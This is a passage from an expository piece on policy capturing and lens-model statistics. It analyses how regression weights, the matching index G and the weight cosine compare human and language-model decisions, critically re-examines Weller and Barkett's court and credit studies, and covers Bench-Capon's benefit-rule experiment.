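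Giving the staff some of the same files twice is another way to find out how much of the disagreement comes from them. If the 0.7 reflects only slips of attention that are new each time, the staff's second scores will correlate with their first at 0.49, and they will agree with themselves on only 66% of files. The model can hardly do better when the staff's consistency is 0.7.

Real deciders seem to be steadier than that. In *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique*, Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues (2021) found an average correlation of 0.78 between people's first and second judgements of the same cases, though only 164 of the 955 studies they examined had reported one. If two people with the same policy make unrelated slips and each approve half the cases, a correlation of 0.78 means they would agree on about 78% of yes/no decisions.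 A perfectly consistent model with that policy would correlate with either of them at √0.78 = 0.88 and agree on about 84%. Since a model can't predict slips, a much higher rate would suggest that either the files were easier than assumed or the model already had access to the decisions.

These calculations concern the scores behind the decisions. If the office codes approvals as 1 and refusals as 0 and runs an ordinary regression, R will be only about 0.80 even for a perfectly consistent decider who approves the top half, because a straight line can't fit a jump from 0 to 1. Asking both sides for ratings works better, as does using a logistic version of the equation, which *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* does.

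### What the lens studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth did a meta-analysis of 78 papers on lens studies from 1954 to 2006. The papers covered 259 task environments, with an average of 19 judges who each made 88 judgements. Nearly all these studies compared people's judgements with actual outcomes, and Karelaia and Hogarth left out those that used another person's judgements as the standard.

| | Mean |
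|---|---|
| Achievement (r) | 0.55 |
| Matching (G) | 0.81 |
| Judge's consistency | 0.80 |
| Predictability of the environment | 0.79 |
| Leftover correlation (C) | 0.05 |

The median G was even higher, at 0.91. The three main factors have almost the same mean, so imperfect weights reduced people's accuracy about as much as their inconsistency did. When an office's model disagrees with its staff, then, the weights are not necessarily the cause.

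However, the averages overstate the matching to expect in an office with long application forms. Mean G was 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more, and every field study was in the second group. Karelaia and Hogarth also found lower matching where the cues were correlated, even after controlling for the number of cues. This is surprising, because different weights should produce more similar scores when cues are correlated. It is not clear why matching was lower instead.

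Experts had a lower mean G than novices, 0.68 against 0.83, but the two groups worked on different tasks. After Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences in predictability and in C, expertise had no significant effect on matching, though experts applied their policies more consistently. The mean C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, possibly because experts used relevant information that the researchers hadn't coded, or combined the cues in ways that a weighted sum doesn't capture.

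The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers and again describes average achievement as fairly high. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) used stricter inclusion criteria, excluding studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task. Mean achievement across their 31 studies, with 49 tasks, was only 0.39. That exclusion probably explains much of the difference, since Karelaia and Hogarth's average was 0.60 for tasks with learning and 0.44 for tasks without it.

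Kaufmann and colleagues then corrected for measurement error. If a judge gives different answers to the same case on different days, the answers can't correlate perfectly with anything else. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. It raised mean achievement from 0.39 to 0.45 and mean G from 0.63 to 0.77. In medicine, G rose from 0.61 to 0.82.

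The correction to G is debatable. A judge's slips lower R, but over many cases they average out of the fitted weights, so they lower G mainly in small studies. With eight uncorrelated cues, 20 cases and a consistency of 0.8, two judges with identical policies would show a G of only about 0.8, because the regression estimates their weights imprecisely. With 200 cases, G would be about 0.98. The correction may raise G too much in large studies, but the reason for it is sound, and an office should not read much into a G of 0.8 from a handful of files.

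### Where a captured policy can mislead

When cues are correlated, the common measures of a cue's importance often disagree. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for the raw regression weight, which does not depend on how the cues are correlated. But the office has to estimate that weight from its files, and the estimate becomes less precise as the correlation rises. If income and savings correlate at 0.9, the margin of error on each weight is about 2.3 times as wide as with uncorrelated cues, and the office would need more than five times as many files to get the same precision.

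Leaving out a cue can do more damage. The model described earlier relied on years at the current address instead of missed payments. If the office codes only income and missed payments, the regression will still give missed payments a negative weight, because people with missed payments also tend to have moved recently in these files. The model's captured policy will then look much like the staff's, and the office will mistake the model's shortcut for process alignment. C only partly protects against this mistake. A C well above zero suggests that the model and the staff share some influence beyond the fitted weights, but C can easily be zero if only the model uses an unlisted cue.

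Tidy test cases can also change how people make judgements. In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002), 40 recruiters judged either 60 résumés or profiles that listed the corresponding cues. With the profiles, the cues accounted for more of the variance in the judgements and the recruiters agreed with each other more, but they used the cues differently. The study of nurses found lower matching with physically simulated patients than with written cases, although the nurses were just as consistent. If an office captures its staff's policy from neat summaries and the model's from complete files, it might mistake an effect of the format for a difference between the staff and the model.

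Some rules don't fit a weighted sum well, and G can hide how they differ. Suppose two clerks see only whether an applicant has good income and good savings. Half the applicants have good income, half have good savings, and the two are unrelated. One clerk approves applicants who have both, while the other approves applicants who have either. An ordinary regression gives each cue a weight of 0.5 for both clerks, so G is exactly 1. Yet the clerks disagree about the half of applicants who have only one of the two.

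The difference shows up in the constant term, which sets the overall level of approval and is −0.25 for the strict clerk and +0.25 for the lenient one. It also shows up in C, which is −1 because wherever the weighted sum is too low for one clerk, it is too high for the other by the same amount. An office that compares only weights can therefore miss a large difference in thresholds. To capture a rule such as a preference for one or two existing loans over none or five, the office can add squares and products of the cues to the regression, provided it suspects such a rule and has enough files to fit the extra terms.

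### Regression and thinking aloud

An equation can fit somebody's decisions well without showing the order in which they consider the facts, as Hoffman recognised when he called such equations paramorphic. Kleinmuntz studied the process more directly by having clinical psychologists and neurologists think aloud into a tape recorder while they made diagnoses, then building computer programs from what they said. The programs worked through branching sequences of questions instead of adding up all the cues.

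In *Linear Regression and Process-Tracing Models of Judgment* (1979), Einhorn, Kleinmuntz and Kleinmuntz argued that a regression and a step-by-step model can describe the same judgement process at different levels of detail. For example, a clerk might refuse anybody with three missed payments, then look at the income of the remaining applicants. A regression estimates how much each cue matters across all the files. A step-by-step model also shows that the clerk never looks at the income of the people refused at the first step. The office may need that detail to tell an applicant why a higher income would not have helped.

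In an experiment with 31 people who made buy or no-buy decisions on 45 stocks, step-by-step models built from the accounts they gave afterwards of how they decided reproduced their decisions better than linear models did. The accounts may still have been incomplete, since different sequences of steps can lead to the same purchases, but the result is a reason not to assume that the regression is the best available description.

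*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) criticises this tradition more broadly, arguing that by modelling achievement, researchers made the outcome of judgement their main subject instead of the process behind it. It proposes a *diffusion lens model* as a more process-oriented alternative. Diffusion models in general treat a decision as evidence that builds up over time until it reaches a boundary.

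### Doctors and their guidelines

The staff's captured policy may also differ from the written one. Smith, Gilhooly and Walker (2003), in *Factors influencing prescribing decisions in the treatment of depression*, gave 20 patient descriptions to 40 general practitioners in the Grampian region of Scotland and asked about treatment. They captured each doctor's policy and compared it with a policy derived from the clinical guidelines.

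The guidelines gave more weight to how long the symptoms had lasted. The doctors also gave weight to particular symptoms, such as suicidal thoughts and disturbed sleep, and to the patient's preferred treatment. They prescribed antidepressants more often than the guidelines recommended, and their policies varied considerably. Kaufmann and colleagues' summary of the study lists eight cues and reports a correlation of 0.53 between the doctors' judgements and those of a guideline expert.

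With only 20 cases for eight cues, each doctor's weights must be fairly uncertain. The averages over 40 doctors are more reliable, and follow-up interviews support the finding about duration. *Clinical guidelines on depression* (Smith, Walker and Gilhooly, 2004) reports interviews with 11 doctors who had taken part in one of two such surveys. The guidelines advised prescribing only after four symptoms had been present for at least two weeks. One doctor objected to making patients wait when the diagnosis already seemed clear: "why should they be miserable for a week". Others found the guidelines too inflexible for patients with several illnesses or complained that specialists were unavailable.

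At least some of the gap was therefore deliberate disagreement with the guidelines, though 11 interviews can't establish how much. A model that learned from these doctors' prescriptions might reproduce their concern with sleep and suicidal thoughts very well and still be poorly aligned with the guidelines, while one that followed the guidelines would regularly disagree with the doctors. A health service has to decide whether the doctors or the guidelines set the target policy before it measures process alignment.

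### An average that nobody follows

Using the staff's practice as the target is also difficult if the staff don't share one. Researchers for the US Air Force addressed this early on by clustering regression equations to find how many different policies a group of judges held, according to recollections published by the Brunswik Society (2022). Christal's technique, JAN, starts with a separate equation for each judge. It then merges the pair whose decisions a single equation can predict with the least loss of accuracy, and repeats this until one equation covers everybody. A sharp loss of accuracy at some step suggests that the merger combined people with different policies.

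Differences of this kind are common, though not universal. Viswesvaran and Barrick (1992), in *Decision-Making Effects on Compensation Surveys*, studied compensation specialists choosing samples for a simulated wage survey. Most relied heavily and consistently on two of the available cues. The specialists' policies differed by more than statistical noise, and experience with salary surveys did not explain the differences. Dulebohn and Martocchio, in *Employees' perceptions of the distributive justice of pay raise decisions*, found three groups with different views of what makes a raise fair among 414 employees of a single university, though the employees were judging raises, not awarding them.

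In a set of 3,104 pay decisions by 97 managers at one large non-profit organisation, sampling error and unreliable measurement accounted for a major part of the differences between managers. An office should check for both before it concludes that its clerks disagree. With few files per clerk, the fitted weights will differ even if all the clerks follow the same policy.

Real disagreement among clerks can make an office's overall policy misleading. Suppose half the clerks score files only on income and the other half only on savings, all with perfect consistency. The two cues are uncorrelated and equally spread out, and the office assigns files at random. A regression on all the scores together gives income and savings equal weights, which no clerk uses, and an R of about 0.71. The office could easily conclude that its clerks weigh both cues equally but apply those weights inconsistently,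 when in fact each clerk consistently uses only one cue.

The agreement rate doesn't help the office choose a model either. If each decider approves half the applicants and the scores follow a bell curve, a model that weighs both cues equally will agree with every clerk on 75% of files. A model that uses only income will agree with half the clerks on all their files and with the other half on 50% of theirs, which also averages 75%. Any mixture of the two cues with positive weights gives the same average. The office can tell these models apart by recording who decided each file and calculating the model's agreement with each clerk separately, but it still has to choose which policy it wants.

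## Regression on language models' decisions: courts and credit

In a paper released in May 2026 and revised in June, Weller and Barkett applied policy capturing to language models. They fitted a single regression to an organisation's past decisions, took the resulting policy as the target, and measured how far the weights in the models' decisions departed from it. They tested this method, the Contextualized Alignment Lens Model (CALM), on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and on a widely used set of German consumer loans.

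### How CALM works

CALM needs a set of old cases, the same cues for each case, and the organisation's decision on each. A language model reads the case profiles and makes its own decisions. Weller and Barkett then fit one logistic regression to the organisation's decisions and another to the model's, using identical cues:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of a yes, the x's are the cues, β₀ is the constant term and the other β's are the cue weights. A cue with several categories, such as type of housing, becomes several yes/no columns. Weller and Barkett rescale every column so that the weights are comparable.

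They use *ridge* regression, which fits weights to the decisions but adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Without the penalty, a regression with dozens of overlapping cues can produce very large weights that mostly reflect chance.

The weight cosine compares the organisation's list of weights, a, with the model's, b:

cosine = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Suppose the staff's weights are 1 for income and −1 for missed payments. A model with weights of 2 and −2 has a cosine of 1, because the cosine ignores the overall size of the weights. A model that uses only income has a cosine of 0.71. A model that counts income and missed payments equally in the applicant's favour has a cosine of 0, and one that reverses both of the staff's weights has a cosine of −1.

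Each model decided the cases under three prompts. The baseline prompt contained only the case profile. A second prompt first described the organisation's fitted policy in words, calling high-weight cues strong indicators and lower-weight ones moderate or weak. A third told the model how its baseline weights differed from the organisation's and asked it to correct itself.

### The human rights court

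Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial. Weller and Barkett had ten models from American, European and Chinese companies decide 1,000 Article 6 cases. The court had found a violation in half of them. Weller and Barkett described each case by 45 yes/no cues in nine groups, covering matters such as delay, legal counsel and the integrity of the tribunal.

At baseline, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest weight cosine with the court, at 0.844, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast at 0.842, GPT-5.4 at 0.824, Qwen 3.6 Plus at 0.750, Gemma 4 at 0.710 and Minimax M2.7 at 0.592. The other four were close to zero or negative: Mistral Large at 0.083, DeepSeek-v3.2 at 0.062, Claude Haiku 4.5 at −0.057 and GPT-5.4-nano, which is made by the same company as GPT-5.4-mini, at −0.211. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted a model's place in this order.

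Models that weighed the cues more like the court also matched its decisions more often. Across the ten models and three prompts, the correlation between cosine and accuracy was 0.85. An organisation that knew only the agreement rates could therefore have ranked these models fairly well by how closely their weights matched the court's.

This is roughly what theory predicts if the cues are only weakly correlated, because the agreement rate then depends directly on the angle between the two lists of weights. So the court study isn't an example of a model reaching an organisation's decisions by a different process. The models probably didn't agree with the court often enough for that anyway.

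The regression on the court's own decisions had an AUC of 0.714. AUC is the probability that the formula scores a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen non-violation, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect formula gives 1. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.714 corresponds to about 66% correct decisions. A perfectly consistent model with the court's fitted weights would therefore match the court on only about two thirds of the cases. With uncorrelated cues, a model whose weights have a cosine of 0.84 with the court's would match it on about 63% of cases, compared with 59% for a cosine of 0.6 and 50% for a cosine of 0. The standard error of accuracy on 1,000 cases is about 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy can therefore separate models with roughly the right weights from models with unrelated ones, but it only just separates a cosine of 0.84 from one of 0.6.

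The 45 cues also leave out much of what influenced the judges, who may have responded to facts that nobody coded or to particular combinations of facts. A high cosine means a model matches the part of the court's practice that a weighted sum of these cues can describe.

The coding may also have favored GPT-5.4-mini, which coded the cues from the cases and then came first among the models tested. If it tends to record a problem with legal counsel whenever a trial looks unfair overall, that cue would reflect its general impression of the case, and it might rely on the cue more than another model would. Any advantage was probably small, since Grok had practically the same cosine and GPT-5.4-nano, from the same family, had the lowest. Lawyers could check by coding a sample of the cases themselves.

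### What the weight cosine measures

The matching index, G, depends on the files that the two policies are applied to, but the weight cosine does not. The two measures are equal when the cues are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but can otherwise differ widely.

Consider two lenders who look at income and existing debt, both on scales with a standard deviation of 1. One gives income a weight of 1 and debt −0.8. The other gives income 0.8 and debt −1. Their cosine is 1.6/1.64, or 0.98, so they look almost identical. Now suppose that people with higher incomes also borrow more, and the correlation between income and debt is 0.9. The formula for the correlation between two scores gives

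G = (1.6 − 0.9 × 1.64) / (1.64 − 0.9 × 1.6) = 0.124 / 0.2 = 0.62

If both lenders approve half their applicants and the scores follow a bell curve, they agree on only about 71% of them.

For an applicant two standard deviations above average in both income and debt, one lender's score is +0.4 and the other's is −0.4. When income and debt rise together, they largely cancel out in both scores, so a small difference between the weights decides many cases.

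The table compares these lenders with the pair from the earlier example, in which one used only income and the other only savings.

| Policies | Weight cosine | Agreement if the two cues correlate at 0.9 | Agreement if they are uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income − 0.8 × debt against 0.8 × income − debt | 0.98 | 71% | 93% |
| Income only against savings only | 0 | 86% | 50% |

G is the more useful measure for an office that wants to know how similarly a model will score this year's files. The cosine is more informative about what will happen if the applicants change. Weller and Barkett used the cosine as their main measure, but they also calculated the correlation between the two sides' probabilities of a yes on each case, which is closely related to G.

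Neither the cosine nor G depends on the threshold. If two models have identical weights but one approves the top 5% of applicants and the other the top 65%, both measures equal 1, although the models disagree on 60% of applicants. An office should also compare approval rates.

The ridge penalty can make two policies look more alike than they are, because it spreads weight over correlated cues. Suppose income and savings have a correlation of 0.9. An ordinary (not logistic) ridge regression with a penalty equal to a tenth of the number of files would give the income-only lender weights of about 0.73 for income and 0.23 for savings, and would give the savings-only lender the reverse. The cosine between the two sets of weights would be 0.57 instead of 0.

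Estimation noise usually has the opposite effect. With 45 uncorrelated cues, 1,000 cases and a fit as modest as the court's, even a model with the court's true weights would have a cosine of only about 0.9, because the regression estimates those weights imperfectly. GPT-5.4-mini's 0.844 may therefore be close to the best that any model could achieve at baseline. To check this, one could split the court's cases randomly into halves, fit its policy to each half and calculate the cosine between the two. Under the same assumptions, this cosine would be between 0.6 and 0.7, even though both halves come from the same court.

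Chance alone makes the cosine between two unrelated lists of 45 weights vary around 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. GPT-5.4-nano's −0.211 is therefore weak evidence that it reversed the court's policy, and the four lowest models may simply have had weights unrelated to the court's.

### Five models as loan officers

The German credit data contain 1,000 cases, each with 20 cues, such as the length of the loan, the applicant's credit history and time with the current employer. Of these cases, 700 are labeled good and 300 bad. Weller and Barkett treated these labels as the bank's decisions. They gave the cases to five of the ten models and compared the results on 600 cases, half labeled good and half bad.

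| Model | Weight cosine | Accuracy | All cases approved | Good cases approved | Bad cases approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.057 | 53.5% | 9.2% | 13% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.025 | 52.5% | 5.5% | 8% | 3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.043 | 48.8% | 37.5% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.033 | 48.3% | 68.0% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.246 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 45% | 56% |

The last two columns follow from each model's accuracy and approval rate. Three of the five models approved bad cases more often than good ones. Because half the cases are good and half are bad, chance agreement is 50% whatever a model's approval rate, so kappa equals 2 × accuracy − 1, which here lies between −0.12 and 0.07. A logistic regression fitted to the labels was right on 71.5% of cases.

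Weller and Barkett point out that the models had very different policies but nearly the same accuracy. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini must have disagreed on at least 62.5% of the applicants, yet their accuracy differed by only four points. But someone who ignores the files will also score about 50% on such a set, whether they approve 5% of applicants or 68%. The result shows that models with different policies can fail equally, but it is not evidence that they can all reach an organisation's decisions.

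A regression on the models' own decisions had an AUC of between 0.907 and 0.944, so they applied some policy quite consistently, and erratic decisions don't explain their failure. In the lens model's terms, consistency was high but the match between the weights was close to zero. The exact cosines are less certain, particularly for DeepSeek, which approved only 33 of the 600 applicants and so provided few approvals for the regression.

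The reported correlation between process and accuracy in the credit data differs widely between versions of the paper. Weller and Barkett's conference abstract gives a correlation of 0.15 and says the relationship collapsed. The revised paper gives 0.77, but this falls to 0.36 without one model, GPT-5.4-nano. Excluding it leaves at most 12 combinations of model and prompt, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The revised paper still concludes that the relationship is absent in the credit data, which these numbers don't establish.

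### What the credit labels record

A regression on the labels can reveal the bank's policy only if the labels are the bank's decisions. The corrected version of the data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), defines the label as whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. The best-known version, the repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), describes the labels as classifying people as "good or bad credit risks", which could easily be read as a loan officer's verdict.

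Other documentation confirms this. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), which draws on Grömping's 2019 report on errors in the data, the bank had judged all these people creditworthy and lent to them between 1973 and 1975. The label records whether they paid every instalment on time. The University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen* reproduces a German codebook that also describes 1,000 former borrowers, 30% of whom failed to repay as agreed.

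The bank approved all 1,000 loans, and no regression can recover a lending policy from data without refusals. Weller and Barkett instead fitted the weighting of cues that best predicts repayment among people to whom the bank had already lent. The credit study is therefore a traditional lens study, which compares a judge with an outcome, and it cannot measure whether the models decide as the bank did.

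This also means that the 70% share of good cases, which Weller and Barkett use as the bank's historical rate, isn't an approval rate. It isn't the bank's normal repayment rate either, because whoever drew the sample deliberately overrepresented bad loans. After a self-correction prompt stating that it approved too few applicants compared with the 70%, Grok approved 99.5% of them. Weller and Barkett reasonably treat this as a breakdown and leave it out of their analysis of weights, although it is the result in the study closest to the bank's actual decisions.

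### When the words are wrong

The 1994 version also has serious errors in its code table, the list of what each category means. The table below compares three of its descriptions with those in the German codebook.

| Cue and code | Description in 1994 | Description in the German codebook | Share of good loans | Share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account, 4 | No checking account | At least 200 marks in the account, or a salary account for at least a year | 50% | 15% |
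| Credit history, 4 | Critical account, or other credits elsewhere | Earlier credits at this bank settled properly | 35% | 17% |
| Property, 1 | Real estate | None, or unknown | 32% | 20% |

Errors like these usually do little harm to a statistical model, which is fitted only to the codes. If code 4 goes with repayment, the regression will give it a favourable weight whatever its description in the code table. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* makes this point about another error in the table, which reverses the labels for foreign workers. A language model, however, reads the descriptions. If a profile lists a "critical account", a sensible model will count that against an applicant who in fact repaid every earlier loan.

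Weller and Barkett cite the 1994 version. They describe their credit coefficients as corrected, but it is unclear whether the correction covered the descriptions that the models read. If the models read the 1994 descriptions, that might explain much of their poor performance. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad loans, a lender who approved every applicant with code 4 for their checking account, and no one else, would be right about 67% of the time, not far below the regression's 71.5%. A lender who believed that code 4 meant "no checking account", and so refused those applicants and approved everyone else, would be right about 33% of the time.

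GPT-5.4-nano's 44.2% is almost three standard errors below chance, as we would expect if its reading of the file was partly reversed. Not every error would mislead a model this way. People given the mistaken description "real estate" repaid relatively often, so a model that favoured property owners would have benefited from that error. Rerunning the models with the corrected descriptions would be an easy way to find out how much the errors matter.

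Weller and Barkett suggest that accuracy tracks process alignment where an organisation's norms are stable and public, as at the court, but not where they are contested, as in old lending decisions. The comparison can't test this because the credit labels record what borrowers did, not what the bank valued. Testing it would require a file of real approvals and refusals.

Five models given the same 600 profiles had approval rates ranging from 5.5% to 68%, a finding that doesn't depend on the labels. A bank that chose between these models without checking their thresholds would in effect be choosing between very different lending policies.

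### Sex, marital status and foreign workers

Weller and Barkett also calculated the weight of attributes protected by discrimination law. In the regression on the labels, the combined cue for marital status and sex had a relative weight of 0.16, and foreign-worker status had 0.13. These are similar to the weights for housing and property (both 0.16) and length of employment (0.17). Both protected cues had less weight in the models' baseline decisions, and Weller and Barkett report that the models resisted the higher weights when the prompt stated the policy.

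These weights can't show that the bank discriminated, because the labels record repayment. The German codebook's figures imply that 37 of the 1,000 borrowers were foreign workers and that 33 of them (89%) repaid, compared with 69% of the others. In a simple comparison, being a foreign worker therefore predicts repayment, which could itself be a result of discrimination. If the bank demanded more of foreign workers than of other applicants, only the safest foreign workers would have received loans, and they would have repaid unusually often. A regression on repayment would then give foreign workers a favourable weight even though the bank had treated them worse.

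The weight of 0.13 is also based on very few people, since the balanced set of 600 cases would contain about 18 foreign workers, four of them with bad loans.

Rescaling also makes the weights of rare cues harder to interpret. It multiplies a cue's raw effect by the cue's standard deviation, which is 0.5 for a yes/no cue that applies to half the applicants but only 0.17 for one that applies to 3%. If two such cues have the same rescaled weight, the rare one has about three times as large an effect on each applicant it applies to. An auditor who looked only at rescaled weights could miss that a model treats a small minority very harshly.

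Nobody can recover borrowers' sex from the file, because single men share a code with women who are married, separated or divorced. According to the codebook, the category codes are points based on experienced loan officers' assessments, so the officers may have rated these groups alike. Foreign workers have 1 point and everyone else has 2. If the codes really are ratings, they are the closest thing in the data to the staff's own policy, and they place foreign workers lower even though those in the sample repaid more often.

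Weller and Barkett suggest that the models appear resistant because training discourages them from using protected attributes, which is plausible. But the prompt changed the weights the models gave to cues very little overall, so small changes on the protected cues indicate special resistance only if the weights on other cues changed more.

### Stating the policy in the prompt

An organisation that finds its model gives the wrong weights to the factors in a decision can try telling it the right ones. In the court study, this helped the worst models considerably.

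| Model | Cosine at baseline | Cosine with the court's policy stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.211 | 0.695 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.057 | 0.625 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.592 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.844 | 0.889 |

Eight of the ten models moved towards the court, although only the gains of GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku and Minimax were statistically significant. The models already close to the court had little room to improve.

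Claude Haiku stopped at 0.625 because it either followed the stated policy only in part or combined it with its own view of the cases. The prompt described weights only as strong, moderate or weak, but this loss of detail is too small to explain the result. If an organisation's weights are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, replacing them with three grades still gives a cosine of about 0.99 with the exact weights. Noise in the court's estimated weights limits the result at baseline but not with this prompt, which stated those same estimates.

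The gains mainly show that a model can follow instructions about weights. To learn whether the instructions also describe the organisation well, an office should fit the policy to some of its files and test the prompted model on others.

Asking models to correct themselves was riskier. Claude Haiku gained even more from that prompt than from the stated policy and reached about 0.70, but Grok, which had been one of the best models, fell from 0.842 to about 0.50.

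In the credit study, stating the policy raised the cosine by 0.01 to 0.24, and no model's cosine exceeded 0.21. Weller and Barkett see this as evidence that the remedy is unreliable where values are contested. The code table suggests a more mundane explanation. If the prompt used the 1994 descriptions, it would have had to present a "critical account" as a good sign, and a model might well give that instruction little weight.

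In *JudgeProfile* (2026), a prompt improved a model's verdicts but moved its weights away from the target. The study examines *LLM judges*, language models that decide which of several answers is better. It fits each judge's verdicts to 87 attributes of the answers, such as correctness, empathy and length, and compares the resulting weights with those that best predict the preferred answers in a reference dataset. Its results for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, include tests of a prompt with a rubric of six attributes and of a method called reweighting, which replaces the judge's own weights with fitted ones.

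| Method | Accuracy | Weight cosine |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 63.8% | 0.59 |
| Rubric with six attributes in the prompt | 66.8% | 0.54 |
| Reweighting with the same six attributes | 68.6% | 0.57 |
| Reweighting with twelve attributes | 69.2% | 0.67 |

The rubric raised accuracy by three points, although the cosine fell slightly. This result comes from a single small model, but someone who looked only at accuracy would have assumed that the rubric had brought the judge's weights closer to the target. The reweighting results also illustrate the flat maximum, since going from six attributes to twelve raised the cosine by about 0.10 but accuracy by little more than half a point.

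Reweighting suggests that an office that can already write down its weights could have the model extract the cues from each file and use a short formula to weigh them. On the six attributes in the rubric, this was more accurate than asking Qwen to weigh them itself. The office would then know the cue weights and the threshold exactly, and the only uncertainty would be in how the model reads the files. It would lose any ability the model has to handle facts that don't fit the form, which may matter a great deal in a field like human rights law.

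### Right directions, wrong sizes

Survey researchers face a similar question when they use language models in place of human respondents. Hoq and Weninger (*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, 2026) turned each human observation from a well-known survey experiment on perceived accuracy into a prompt and had models answer on a scale from 0 to 10. They then ran the same statistical analysis on the human and model answers. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the effect sizes varied across models and didn't consistently match the human ones.

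Because of the flat maximum, a model that gets the directions of the weights right but their sizes wrong may still agree with an office's staff on most ordinary files.

In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) gave models descriptions of 1,991 Chilean adults, including each person's position on a numerical left-right scale. The models then had to make the same 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals that each person had made. Gemma 4-12B matched the most choices, 57.1%, but its simulated left-wing and right-wing people were only 39% as far apart as the real ones. Qwen3-32B matched fewer choices, 52.3%, but reproduced 59% of that distance.

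Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then changed the prompt for Qwen3-32B slightly, labelling the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right". They measured how strongly each proposal divided left from right among the real Chileans and among the simulated ones, and calculated the correlation between the two measures. With the proposals in their original order, the correlation rose from −0.44 to 0.41, perhaps because the model had misinterpreted the unlabelled numbers. The labels changed 28% of the model's choices, but average agreement with the real people rose by only about four points. An analyst tracking only the agreement rate would have seen a slight improvement and missed the reversal in the political pattern.

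Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed between 12% and 31% of the models' choices in the main comparisons across Chile, France and Brazil. No organisation would include position on the page in its target policy, and a regression will miss its effect unless someone varies the order and records it. Fitted weights therefore describe a model together with a particular prompt and layout. An office that rewrites its prompt or redesigns its application form needs to estimate the weights again.

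## Training experiments in which the true rule is known

An office that fits a regression to its staff's decisions can't compare the result with the staff's real policy, because nobody has written that policy down. Researchers can avoid this problem by making up a rule themselves. They use it to decide thousands of invented cases, train a model on those decisions, and measure the model's accuracy on new cases of the same kind. Then they test the model on a *dedicated test set*, whose cases it can get right only if it has learned one particular condition of the rule.

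For the loan office, such a set might contain applicants who all earn 3,000 euros a month and differ only in how many payments they have missed. The staff's rule approves those who missed at most one and refuses the rest. A model that ignores missed payments will give all of them the same answer, however well it did on the old files.

### A benefit with six conditions

The classic experiment of this kind comes from Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*. He invented a benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

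1. The applicant is at least 60 (for a woman) or 65 (for a man).
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is married to the patient.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The applicant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

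These conditions depend on 12 facts about each applicant, to which Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones. He trained three neural networks (programs that adjust many internal numbers until their answers match the examples) on 2,400 cases. Half of the applicants qualified. His program divided the other half equally among the conditions, made each applicant fail the assigned condition, and filled in the rest of their facts at random.

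On 2,000 new cases, the networks' accuracy was between 98.75% and 99.25%. Bench-Capon then invented applicants who met every condition except possibly the one about age, and varied their age from 0 to 100. Two of the networks approved them at virtually any age. The third, which had the lowest overall accuracy, used age and sex to some extent, but it approved people who were far too young and set the qualifying ages for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. None of the networks used the distance to the hospital.

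Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software, training every network 50 times on freshly generated data. They likened dedicated test sets to unit tests, which programmers use to check each component of a program separately. Average accuracy was again about 99% on ordinary cases, but 50% on the distance condition and between 50% and 53% on the age condition.

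A network that approved everyone would score 50% on the distance test and 42.5% on the age test. Judging by their age scores, the networks must have refused some applicants who were too young, but only about one in six if they approved everyone who was old enough. The age results also varied much more between training runs than ordinary accuracy did, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points against 0.2, as one would expect from an underspecified procedure.

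### One useful case in 2,400

The refused applicants in these data failed 4.1 of the six conditions on average, so a network could identify nearly all of them without having learned every condition.

Bench-Capon calculated the accuracy a network could reach using only four conditions. Of the 1,200 refused applicants in a set of 2,400, the program had designed 800 to fail one of those four, so the network would reject them all. It would wrongly accept any of the other 400 who happened to meet all four. If each condition is met half the time, the probability of that is 1/2⁴, or 1/16, so the network would wrongly accept 25 people and its accuracy would be 98.95%. This is very close to what the networks achieved.

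His assumption of one half was too high. With the ranges that Steging and colleagues used, a random applicant has a 19% chance of having paid enough contributions and a 30% chance of having little enough capital. A network that applied the other four conditions perfectly but ignored age and distance would therefore make only about six errors in 2,400 and score 99.8%, so learning the two missing conditions would have raised its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

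The networks also had very little data from which to learn them. Only the cases of refused applicants who meet the other five conditions show the effect of distance by itself. With these ranges, a training set of 2,400 cases contains on average one such applicant.

### Choosing the training cases

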